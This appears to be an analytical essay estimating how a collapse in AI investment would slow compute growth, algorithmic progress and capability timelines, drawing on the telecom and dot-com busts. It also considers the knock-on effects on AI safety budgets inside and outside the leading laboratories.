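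An original idea usually needs several rounds of funding before it earns anything. In a related paper, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that investors who expect money to be scarce later back less innovative firms now, and that extremely novel technologies may need a "hot" market to get through their first years. Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, in *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, review a growing literature in which the amount of venture money affects which firms get backing, even when the available opportunities are the same. If so, an AI crash would do the most harm to startups with new methods and no customers, while companies with established methods could carry on.

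### What happened to research

Research spending fell much less than capital investment did. American companies spent $180.4 billion of their own money on research in 2000 and $181.6 billion in 2001, according to SSTI's *Despite Downturn, Industry R&D Holds Steady in 2001*. They spent $174.4 billion in 2002. Including work for the government, the total fell by 3.9% that year. *Largest Single-Year Decline in U.S. Industrial R&D Expenditures Reported for 2002* (Wolfe, 2004) describes this as the largest drop since the National Science Foundation's survey began in 1953. The foundation redesigned its sample in 2002, so part of the drop may come from that change.

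The same companies cut their American workforce by about 8% in 2002, twice as much as they cut research spending, which suggests that managers protected research. But in most of industry, growth in research spending still paused for a few years. Companies' research spending had grown by 8.9% a year after inflation between 1994 and 2000, and if it had kept growing at that rate, it would have been about a quarter higher in 2002 than it was.

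Research suffered more in the industries where the boom had been strongest. After inflation, manufacturers cut research spending by 11.7% in 2002, while other industries increased it by 4%, according to SSTI. In telecommunications, Noam writes, research "withered" because the equipment makers that did much of it had lost their customers. Lucent, which AT&T had spun off in 1996 along with most of Bell Labs, shed well over half its employees in a few years, partly by spinning off divisions of its own. It had also lent carriers money to buy its equipment, so when carriers failed it lost both the sales and the loans.

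The sharpest contrast was between newer and older firms. Brown and Petersen compared research spending per dollar of assets at firms that had listed since 1970, such as Intel, Apple and Cisco, with that at firms already listed by then, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard.

| | 1998 | 2000 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares sold by newer firms (billions of 2000 dollars) | 8.5 | 45.3 | 7.9 |
| Research per dollar of assets, typical newer firm | 15.4 cents | 18.2 cents | 12.8 cents |
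| Research per dollar of assets, typical older firm | 8.9 cents | 7.3 cents | 6.8 cents |

The typical newer firm cut its ratio of research spending to assets by 30% in two years, and the ratio was still well below its 1990s level in 2003 and 2004. The ratio hardly changed at older firms. Brown and Petersen estimate from 35 years of data that a newer firm that sells a dollar less in new shares spends about 15 cents less on research in the same year. The average newer firm's share sales fell by 96 cents per dollar of assets between 2000 and 2002. At 15 cents per dollar, research would have fallen by about 14 cents per dollar of assets, which is almost exactly what happened.

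Brown and Petersen argue that falling sales do not explain why newer firms cut research, because older firms in the same industries did not cut. This is reasonable, though the newer firms may have specialized in the products whose sales fell furthest, such as internet equipment. Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing innovation and growth*, find a similar split during the 1990s boom. Research at young high-tech firms, but not at mature ones, depended on cash flow and share sales, and changes in the supply of finance can explain most of the decade's research boom.

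Among today's developers, OpenAI is most like the newer firms, because it has to sell shares every year to pay for its research. Alphabet is more like the older ones, and Anthropic raised enough from its listing to be somewhere in between. This is the best historical evidence for the slowdown position, though it supports a slowdown at particular companies more clearly than one across the field. The 15-cent figure does not apply directly to OpenAI, since the typical firm in the study had about 80 employees when it listed.

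Older firms' share of sales also stopped falling. In the five industries other than drugs, it had shrunk to 39% by 2000, then held roughly steady until 2004, while fewer new firms went public and newer firms grew more slowly. If AI followed the same course, the most capable models would increasingly come from companies that were already rich.

None of these figures measures technical progress. People who think a crash does little harm usually point to internet traffic, which Odlyzko found was still nearly doubling each year after the crash. He told Tech Brew that "traffic kept growing" after Britain's railway mania of the 1840s too, although investors lost heavily. But traffic measures how much people use a technology. The AI equivalent, the number of tokens customers buy, could keep rising for years while the best available model hardly improved.

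The direct evidence on progress is mixed. Manufacturers went on to sell better fiber than the carriers had laid during the boom. But the "All Optical Network", the great technical hope of the late 1990s, would have kept signals as light all the way across a country, and according to IEEE ComSoc it did not exist anywhere 27 years later. Engineers might have failed to build it even with unlimited money. Newer firms also cut research, and nobody can count the inventions it would have produced.

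### How often new technologies have bubbles

The telecom and dot-com crashes are a biased sample because they were so spectacular. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, a 2018 study by Alina Sorescu, Sorin Sorescu, Will Armstrong and Bart Devoldere, gives a better base rate. It tested the share prices of the companies behind 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 for bubbles, meaning a rapid rise followed by a fall, and found them in 37 cases (73%). The bubbles were larger when the innovation was more radical, was more visible to the public at its launch, or could support other products, as smartphones support apps.

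AI has all three features, so on this evidence a bubble in AI shares would be normal. It would reveal little about whether the technology will work. All 51 innovations came from a list of major innovations, yet nearly three-quarters of them had a bubble. The list leaves out technologies that had a bubble but failed, so it cannot show how likely a technology is to succeed after its shares crash.

The companies also did fairly well. They typically sold new shares during the bubble, and sold more when the bubble was bigger. Their shares beat the market over the whole bubble, from beginning to end. Someone who bought before the rise gained even after the fall, though someone who bought at the top did not. INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), the publisher's summary, therefore advises innovative companies to welcome a bubble as a chance to raise money cheaply. Anthropic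 gained this advantage with its record listing in November 2026, during a fall in technology shares. OpenAI postponed its own listing and may have missed the chance.

The economist Randall Morck suggests that manias may be useful to society. Companies normally invest too little in innovation, and a mania for a new technology may make up for the shortfall, even though investors lose money in the crash. By that argument, a crash harms society only if it removes more research than the mania added. The newer firms' research ratio was lower in 2002 than before the boom, which suggests that the crash did this for a few years.

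### Debt, revenue and the need to keep spending more

Most of the carriers had no other business that could bring in money to repay their lenders. The hyperscalers have other businesses, and until recently they paid for their data centers out of profits. But their free cash flow has almost disappeared, and separate companies now do more of the borrowing. Anthropic's $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations is not far below the telecom industry's worldwide debt at the time, unadjusted for inflation. But the payments run to 2045, and Anthropic owes most of the money only as suppliers deliver.

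Lucent's loans to its customers are an uncomfortable precedent for Broadcom's promise to absorb losses on Anthropic's chip lease. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom would both lose a buyer and have to cover the losses. Prof G Media, a business publisher, notes that such circular deals were common late in the dot-com boom and are easy to overlook while customers keep spending.

Those customers are the strongest argument that AI is different. The journalist Thompson (2026) had believed AI was a bubble because of a pattern associated with the economic historian Carlota Perez, in which companies build a new technology's infrastructure too fast and revenue arrives too late. By March 2026 Thompson had begun to think AI was a rare exception, because revenue was surging along with spending. The investor Paul Kedrosky, whom Thompson then interviewed, still saw a bubble. Growth at OpenAI and Anthropic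 has slowed since, but their combined revenue is about $118 billion a year, while many dot-com startups had almost none.

The telecom carriers had millions of paying customers but still lost money because prices fell faster than use grew. The average price Ramp's customers paid per token fell at a rate of about 65% a year in the spring and summer of 2026, the same rate as bandwidth prices after the crash. At that rate, use has to grow 2.9-fold a year to keep revenue level, and internet traffic only doubled each year. Token use has so far grown much faster than that, so the AI laboratories' revenue has risen over the year, while the carriers' fell. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing only in the autumn, when token prices were falling even faster, by 21% in October alone. The laboratories would be in danger if growth in token use slowed to the internet's pace while prices kept falling.

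Global Crossing's mistake is also easy to repeat. Each of the eight carriers probably viewed the other seven the way Sam Altman views other companies' plans for compute. A laboratory might forecast demand for agents correctly and still lose money if competitors' cheap models take more of the business than it expected.

AI also depends more on new investment than the internet did. Once the fiber was in the ground, carriers could double the traffic they served each year by adding equipment at the ends, and they had spare capacity for most of a decade. Users got a better internet with less investment. The most capable AI models have mostly taken more compute than their predecessors, so if investment stopped growing, each new generation would have to improve more through algorithms and less through size. A level budget still buys new and better chips every year, so AI is less fragile than the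 iPhone comparison in the slowdown argument implies. Still, the growth of internet traffic after the crash is a poor guide to how frontier AI would progress after one.

### Fiber and chips

The history of the telecom boom's fiber is less encouraging than people often assume, and the prospects for AI chips after a crash are slightly better. Because optical fiber lasts for decades, while Alphabet expects to use its servers for six years, people conclude that the telecom boom left something useful behind and that an AI crash would not.

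In a 2023 message to the same engineers' mailing list, titled *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, Odlyzko gave his impression that carriers never lit much of the fiber from around 2000, because better fiber was on the market by the time they needed it. He asked whether anyone had solid data, even for one large carrier. Carriers had commonly buried four conduits and pulled fiber through only one, and in at least some cases they later ran new fiber through the empty ones without digging again.

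If Odlyzko is right, an asset's physical durability mattered less than whether something better had replaced it. In AI, the data center building and its grid connection are the equivalent of the conduit, and the chips are the equivalent of the fiber. Data centers take only about 35% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure, so most of that spending today goes to the part that becomes outdated.

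Still, spending has grown so fast that most AI chips are very new, which would help in the first years after a crash. Suppose the hyperscalers had increased their chip spending by 84% a year for six years, the rate at which their total capital expenditure grew over the past year, and then stopped buying chips. The table shows how much of the stock, by value when new, would still be in use if chips last six years, and how much if newer chips make them uneconomic after three.

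| Years after the last purchase | Six-year life | Three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 84% |
| 2 | 94% | 54% |
| 3 | 86% | none |
| 4 | 72% | none |

Spending grew more slowly in the earlier years, so the real stock is somewhat older than this and would shrink faster. But a crash probably wouldn't stop purchases completely. In the telecom crash, investment fell by half. If hardware lasts six years, researchers would have nearly all of today's compute for two or three years, which fits Todd's guess that a cut in investment would take a couple of years to have an effect. If it lasts three years, they would have to replace much of it almost at once.

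How long chips stay in use depends partly on the crash. Companies replace a working chip when a newer one doing the same work would save enough on electricity to justify its cost. If chipmakers sold less, they would have less money to design new chips, as happened to the telecom equipment makers, and existing chips would stay competitive for longer. Researchers would then lose less of their existing compute but wait longer for better chips.

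### Whether a glut would help researchers

After the telecom crash, bandwidth was cheap, which helped new services such as online video grow. Some people expect a similar effect in AI if companies lose interest in agents. The chips that ran them would sit idle, rents would fall, and researchers could afford experiments that are too expensive today.

A laboratory can rent more compute with a smaller budget if the price falls by a larger percentage than the budget. If the rent for chips fell by 88%, as the price of bandwidth did, a laboratory that had lost three-quarters of its budget could still rent about twice as much compute as before.

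Chip rents probably cannot fall as far as fiber prices did after the telecom crash. A company that owns a chip will rent it out for anything above its running cost, because the purchase price is already spent. A strand of fiber costs very little to keep lit, but a data center full of chips needs a great deal of electricity and cooling. If running costs made up 30% of today's rent, the rent could fall by at most 70% before owners switched the chips off. A laboratory with a quarter of its old budget could then rent about 83% of its old compute, compared with 25% if rents had not fallen.

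Long-term contracts further limit the benefit of cheaper compute. A laboratory that agreed a price years in advance still pays that price when rents fall, so Anthropic, with hundreds of billions of dollars of commitments, would gain little unless its suppliers agreed to renegotiate. Organizations with cash and no long contracts, such as universities, new startups and companies that waited, would benefit most. Many of them still could not train frontier models, because the largest training runs need tens of thousands of fast chips in one place with very fast links between them. Cheap compute would help most with smaller experiments on methods, which need far fewer chips.

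A crash in AI might also not produce a glut of chips for rent. Telecom carriers' capacity had grown 125 times as much as demand, and they had no other use for dark fiber. Laboratories and hyperscalers could use idle chips for their own research, and hyperscalers might prefer that to renting them cheaply to a competitor. Small data-center companies that had borrowed to buy chips for one large customer would be more likely to rent or sell at any price, as bankrupt carriers did.

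Research requires money for salaries as well as chips. In 2002, newer firms could buy bandwidth and equipment for much less than two years earlier, but the typical one still cut its research ratio by 30% because it could not raise the money to pay its engineers.

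## How far a fall in funding would delay more capable AI

A fall in AI funding could lengthen timelines, the forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability, for two reasons. Laboratories would have less money for chips and salaries, so their models would improve more slowly. The fall might also show that AI was less promising than investors had believed, in which case timelines should already have been longer. A forecaster who adds a delay for each reason can easily count the same bad news twice.

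### What slower growth in compute does to progress

Forecasters often combine growth in compute and better methods into one measure, "effective compute". It doubles when a laboratory uses twice as many chips or finds a method that needs half as many. With this measure, a rough estimate of the damage from a crash requires four assumptions.

1. Before the crash, training compute grows 5-fold a year, a rate that Epoch AI uses in an essay on how long AI projects take to build.
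2. Algorithmic progress adds another 6-fold a year, the estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind.
3. After the crash, training compute grows only 1.4-fold a year. This is an invented figure, about what a level budget would buy if chips offered 40% more computing per dollar each year.
4. Every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount of capability, so the pace of progress depends on the logarithm of the growth rate.

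Before the crash, effective compute grows 30-fold a year. If algorithms keep improving as before, it then grows 8.4-fold, and the pace relative to the old one is

(ln 1.4 + ln 6) ÷ (ln 5 + ln 6) ≈ 0.63

If algorithmic progress depends wholly on growth in compute, it slows in the same proportion as compute does, and the pace is

ln 1.4 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.21

| | Before the crash | After, if algorithms are unaffected | After, if algorithms depend wholly on compute growth |
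|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in training compute | 5-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Yearly gain from algorithms | 6-fold | 6-fold | about 1.5-fold |
| Pace of progress | 100% | 63% | 21% |
| Time needed for one year of the old progress | 1 year | 1.6 years | 4.8 years |

A crash would slow compute growth only after a delay, because laboratories and cloud companies have already ordered chips for the next couple of years. Suppose, then, that compute keeps growing 5-fold for two years before slowing permanently to 1.4-fold.

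| Arrival of a milestone without a crash | With a crash, algorithms unaffected | With a crash, algorithms wholly dependent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year from now | 1 year | 1 year |
| 3 years from now | 3.6 years | 6.8 years |
| 5 years from now | 6.8 years | about 16 years |

A crash in funding should matter little to someone who expects very powerful AI soon, but a great deal to someone who expects it in five years. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the recent acceleration compounds. On that path, a funding cut would come too late to matter.

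The last row also rests on the harsh assumption that the slump never ends. If compute growth slowed for two years and then returned to its old rate, every later milestone would arrive about nine months late if algorithmic progress were unaffected, or 19 months late if it depended entirely on compute. American business spending on information technology followed roughly this course after 2000.

A one-time loss of funding would delay more capable AI less than a lasting slowdown in growth. If a crash halved the compute available for training and growth then continued at 5-fold a year, the laboratories would recover their earlier level in about five months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) makes a similar point about forecasts, which are much more sensitive to a change in the growth rate than to a constant factor. How long investors stay away is therefore a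 better guide to the delay than how far share prices fall in the first month.

### Whether better methods depend on more compute

The gap between 63% and 21% comes entirely from a disagreement about how much algorithmic progress relies on growing compute. Researchers test ideas by training models, and most ideas fail, so they need many tests, and more chips let them run more. The easy improvements also tend to come first, so if chips limit research, a laboratory needs more and more chips just to keep finding improvements at the same rate. If good researchers or good data are the limit instead, algorithms could keep improving nearly as fast with a constant supply of chips.

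*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that chips limit AI progress and predicts METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time.

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find.
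3. Algorithms can therefore improve at a steady percentage rate only if experimental compute keeps growing. When that growth changes, algorithmic progress settles at its new rate within months.
4. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Given the first three steps, growth in time horizons must be proportional to growth in compute, so halving one halves the other.

With the paper's estimates, and with growth rates in logarithms, the relationship is

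growth in time horizon ≈ 0.454 × (growth in training compute + 0.95 × growth in experimental compute)

The time horizon doubles about every six months if both kinds of compute grow 5-fold a year, and about every 28 months if both grow 1.4-fold a year.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute, so comparing them shows the effect of compute alone. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and tests, and 95% after a correction for how much data each model had. The line bent slightly at the top, which would mean that each extra unit of compute adds less. Whitfill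 and colleagues acknowledge that two families of older models are limited evidence. The test also doesn't measure how algorithms improve, which is the disputed part.

The forecast used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Agents would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% of the time seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because they come later, so more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If the bend at the top of the trend line is real, the delays are longer, and even week-long tasks come seven years late instead of two.

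The paper's dates are already outdated, because by mid-2026 time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every seven. Its proportions may still hold if compute also grew faster than the paper projected.

Whitfill and colleagues also added human researchers to the model. They gave labor about two-thirds of the weight in finding better algorithms and assumed that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slowed progress by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute. Under the same formula, a fall from 5-fold to 1.4-fold compute growth leaves progress at about 31% of its old pace if hiring continues. Hiring might well stop in a crash, since young technology firms cut research after 2000 when they could no longer sell shares.

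By design, the model leaves out the possibility that AI does the research. If agents made the effective research workforce grow tenfold a year, both before and after the crash, the same formula would give 53%.

### Recent evidence on methods and compute

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the strongest recent evidence for the importance of algorithms in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a LessWrong discussion, backslashN's *Shortform* (2026), that figure covers the later stages of training as well as pretraining. Vladimir Nesov commented there that "most" leaves room for the largest models,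 such as Fable, to have used more.

Models can also improve a lot without better pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model in pretraining but scored 137 to o3's 149. Reinforcement learning accounted for most of the difference.

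This doesn't show that algorithms would keep improving if compute stopped growing. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A cheap training run can depend on thousands of earlier experiments that cost a lot. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, calculates that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that spending goes to serving customers, but most of the algorithmic progress Kaplan describes happened while researchers had several times more chips each year.

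Researchers have the same disagreement about why Anthropic's progress has sped up. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. METR estimates the acceleration at 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how it analyzes the tests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a laboratory whose researchers become more productive will also give them more compute for experiments. Allowing for that reduces AI's share to less than half.

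Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which

pace of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a crash cut a laboratory's research compute to a third of what it would have been, but the same people stayed, its software would improve 61% as fast as it would have otherwise. If the laboratory also lost two-thirds of its research labor, the figure would be 33%. The formula alone doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find, so it may be too optimistic about a slump that lasts for years.

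Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts better data as part of software progress, along with better algorithms in the narrow sense. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the two by training small models with combinations of each year's public methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7. If that is also true at the frontier, a laboratory that had to give up some chips could keep much of its progress by keeping the staff who collect and filter data.

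But their experiments used at most 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than the figure in Kaplan's article. The two factors multiply to about 44 over six years, or less than 2-fold a year, compared with an estimated 6-fold a year for the industry. One possible reason for the gap is that some methods help only large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a technique makes a training run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. Laboratories stop getting these gains when training compute stops growing. Davidson expects this to slow progress only a little, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute does not grow much in that time.

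The 6-fold figure is uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold. Across that interval, if a crash left algorithms unaffected, the pace afterwards would range from 44% to 76% of the pace before it. The 21% for wholly dependent algorithms would not change.

It is hard to believe that AI progress doesn't depend on compute at all when researchers want chips so badly. It is also unlikely to depend on compute alone, since laboratories that could no longer buy more chips would put more effort into getting better results from those they had. METR's time-horizon paper predicts that this would offset part of the effect of limits on compute. It seems reasonable to guess that progress would continue at between a third and three-fifths of its old pace for as long as the slump lasted.

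### Slower growth without a crash

Even without a fall in funding, compute could not keep growing 5-fold a year for long. Epoch AI argued in its essay on lead times, the delays between planning a project and using the result, that larger projects take longer to pay off. Investors will not put up a thousand times more money on a guess, so they invest in steps and check the returns from each step before they pay for the next. Each step takes longer than the one before.

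| What a laboratory needs | Rough scale of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

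Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, which was growing 2.2-fold a year. If that growth continued, a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster by about 2030. Longer lead times would delay it to around 2035, even without a fall in funding.

The essay also considers reasons the delay might be shorter. xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, though projects of that size usually take one to two years, and builders can apply for permits before they have the money. Epoch AI thought the added delay might be as little as four months per tenfold increase. So far, growth has been faster than the essay assumed. By You's estimate, compute spending is rising 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI.

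Part of this growth cannot continue indefinitely. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, most of the world's AI compute is outside the leading laboratories, so their compute has been able to grow faster than the total as they take a larger share. Within a few years, they may have so much of it that their compute can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. In a crash, they might for a while get more compute as other users gave it up, but after that, cancelled chip factories would slow their growth.

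Lead times also delay and prolong the damage from a crash. If a chipmaker cancels a factory in 2027, the chips it would have made will be missing from about 2031. Even if investors regain their enthusiasm by 2029, a factory ordered then would not be ready until 2033 or 2034. Chip supply could therefore look misleadingly healthy in the first few years after a crash, while existing orders are still arriving.

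The forum commenter who thought a bust might leave 2031 compute as low as a third of an optimistic projection was describing a much milder slump. Reaching that projection in five years would take roughly 3-fold growth a year, so a threefold shortfall is about one year of growth. The field would be less than five months behind if algorithms kept improving 6-fold a year, or about a year behind if algorithmic progress depended wholly on compute.

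The estimate is mild because the commenter expects some companies to remain financially healthy. Google, for example, could hire researchers from failed competitors and buy their nearly finished data centers. The commenter thought one company would need $40 billion to $80 billion in yearly revenue to sustain this kind of growth, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was already running at $68 billion a year.

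By comparison, five years of growth at 1.4-fold instead of 5-fold would leave compute about 580 times below trend. The estimated delay depends more on which of these two crashes occurs than on the dispute over algorithms. The milder one looks more likely as long as the hyperscalers keep earning money from their other businesses. The harsher one would require lenders and shareholders to withdraw support from all of them for several years.

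### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run gives a rough idea of how little a short interruption may matter. On November 30, 2026, the company said it had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Its other research continued.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the 42-day delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

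The estimated delays in the same model are larger when a laboratory cannot use its newest AI for research. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research. If it did so throughout the period of rapid progress that the group expects, AI able to do all of AI research would come about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland says these figures are medians of very wide distributions.

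A funding crash that only postponed the largest training runs would resemble the six-week delay, and laboratories with multi-year compute contracts might get through a bad year this way. A deeper crash would also take chips and people away from research, at several laboratories at once, so it would delay progress by far more than 5% of its length. The setback also wouldn't grow in simple proportion to the delay. At the same rate, a year's delay in pretraining would set progress back by about three weeks, but a laboratory a year behind on its models would also be doing research with weaker agents. The result also reflects the group's belief that AI will soon speed up AI research enormously, which makes almost any short delay look small. Someone who expects research to stay limited by chips would estimate a larger setback.

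### Chinese laboratories and governments

Money could also come from elsewhere if American investors withdraw. Chinese laboratories are the most obvious source, but they have much less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The comparison leaves out larger Chinese companies, such as Alibaba, so it exaggerates the gap between the two countries.

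Laboratories behind the frontier can catch up quickly because they know what is possible and can learn from existing models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, estimates how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Despite its title, it forecasts a fall of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. At 20-fold a year, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would match the leader's current model in about nine months. At 200-fold it would take about five months, and at 2-fold more than three years.

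If American progress stopped, Chinese laboratories could therefore reach the abandoned frontier fairly soon. Going beyond it would cost more, because they could no longer rely on others to do the expensive work first. A laboratory whose compute grows fivefold a year takes about 17 months to make up a tenfold shortage. If Chinese laboratories kept growing at that rate, they could extend the frontier with a delay of roughly 17 months, or about eight months if their algorithms were as good as the Americans' had been. But a crash might also frighten Chinese investors, and the laboratories would need enough advanced chips.

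Lifland thinks that making the risks from superintelligent AI very small would require many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is far shorter than that. A crash confined to the United States would therefore not slow AI development worldwide for long enough, and the American government might itself fund AI development if its lead shrank.

A government could at first afford to replace a leading laboratory's private funding. Anthropic's compute costs almost $40 billion a year, about 0.6% of the roughly $7 trillion in annual American federal spending. But if that cost kept growing 4-fold a year, it would reach $160 billion in the following year and $640 billion in the year after, about 9% of the budget. A government could keep one or two laboratories at their existing size for a long time, but it could not easily replace exponential growth in private investment.

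The lead-time essay suggests that a government could shorten building times with an "AI Manhattan Project" that spends huge sums at the outset. After a crash, a government might also buy half-finished data centers cheaply. But legislatures can take a year or more to agree on a budget, and researchers who have left for other industries may not come back for a government salary. State support would probably soften a long slump more than a short one.

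### What a crash would reveal about the technology

How much a crash should change a forecast depends on how much more likely a crash is if AI is going to disappoint. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will be able to do most office work within five years. The forecaster puts the chance of a crash in the next two years at 30% if that is true and 50% if it is not. After a crash, the forecaster's probability that AI will be able to do most office work in time should fall from 50% to about 38%. After two years without a crash, it should rise to about 58%, which slightly shortens the forecaster's timeline.

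Among the 51 major innovations in the 2018 study, 73% had bubbles, so a crash is quite likely even if the technology works. If every technology that failed also had a bubble, a burst bubble would lower a 50% belief in eventual success only to about 42%. Even this overstates the drop, since many failures never attract enough investors to have a bubble. The study does not report how quickly the innovations succeeded, so it is a weaker guide to timelines than to the final outcome.

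The cause of the crash should matter more than its size. A rise in interest rates, a conflict over Taiwan or a ban on exports of rare metals could bring down AI shares without revealing anything about AI. If several laboratories released weak new models despite using much more compute, that would be evidence of slower progress. A crash could even be evidence of fast progress, if cheap models improved so quickly that nobody would pay for expensive ones and the laboratories' profits disappeared.

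Forecasters would also already know much of the information in a crash. Suppose a forecaster has lengthened their timelines because agents still cannot handle a furniture shop's complaints without help. If investors then sell their shares for the same reason, the forecaster learns something about investors but nothing new about agents. Share prices are most useful to people who do not follow the technology closely or who suspect that investors have private information.

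Direct measurements are better where they exist. OpenAI recently published how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predicted a fixed sample of its own code after pretraining. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Measures of what the models can do have not accelerated as much, according to Radar Digital, and researchers have not agreed on why. Chip shares fell steeply that autumn, while OpenAI's newest models were improving faster on its measure than earlier ones had.

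## What a fall in funding would do to safety work

A crash that delayed more capable AI would give safety researchers longer to prepare for it, but it would also take away some of their money. Safety work means making AI systems controllable and well behaved, and testing whether they are. The total spent on it is a poor guide to how much a crash would hurt. If safety budgets halved but laboratories took twice as long to build a given system, researchers would get as much done before that system arrived as they would have without a crash:

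safety work done before a milestone = safety work per year × years until the milestone

If AI progress slowed to between a third and three-fifths of its old pace during a slump, the progress that used to take a year would take between 1.7 and 3 years. Annual safety budgets could then fall by 40% at the faster pace, or 67% at the slower one, before researchers got less done by the time AI reached a given level of capability.

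But a fall in funding would affect safety work sooner than capability research. Donors can stop giving within weeks, whereas capability research would hardly slow while existing chip orders were still arriving. The ratio of safety work to capability work would probably fall early in a crash and recover later, if at all.

Chen (2026) asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely the leading laboratories are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, but said their own guess would have been higher. Another wondered whether such a loss would matter, because "funding is worth much less in that world". That is a fair point if dangerous systems are ten years away, but if they are two years away, laboratories could build them with chips they have already ordered, and the lost safety funding would be worth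 as much as ever.

### Safety budgets inside the laboratories

At the third-quarter rate, 1% of Anthropic's compute spending is about $400 million a year, which is more than most charitable funders give to AI safety. Outsiders know little about what share goes to safety, and safety work is hard to separate from product work. One team may use the same methods to teach a model to refuse to help with a cyberattack, which is safety work, and to follow a shop's refund policy, which is product work. Anthropic's published snapshots of how it divides its compute could eventually help, if their categories separate safety from other research.

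Anthropic's legal form gives its directors some freedom to spend on safety. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects, and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, but this duty does not set how much it must spend. Mowshowitz thinks the company's prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow down only if its rivals do too. A month later, Anthropic unilaterally postponed a training run by six weeks, so it was willing to give up something. It had also just raised a record sum and could easily afford the delay.

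The record at other companies is discouraging. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI smarter than people and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. Both of the team's leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get compute and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Microsoft's ethics and society team, which checked products for harm to users, had about 30 members in 2020. The company moved most of them to other teams, then laid off the last few in March 2023 while cutting 10,000 jobs, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI.

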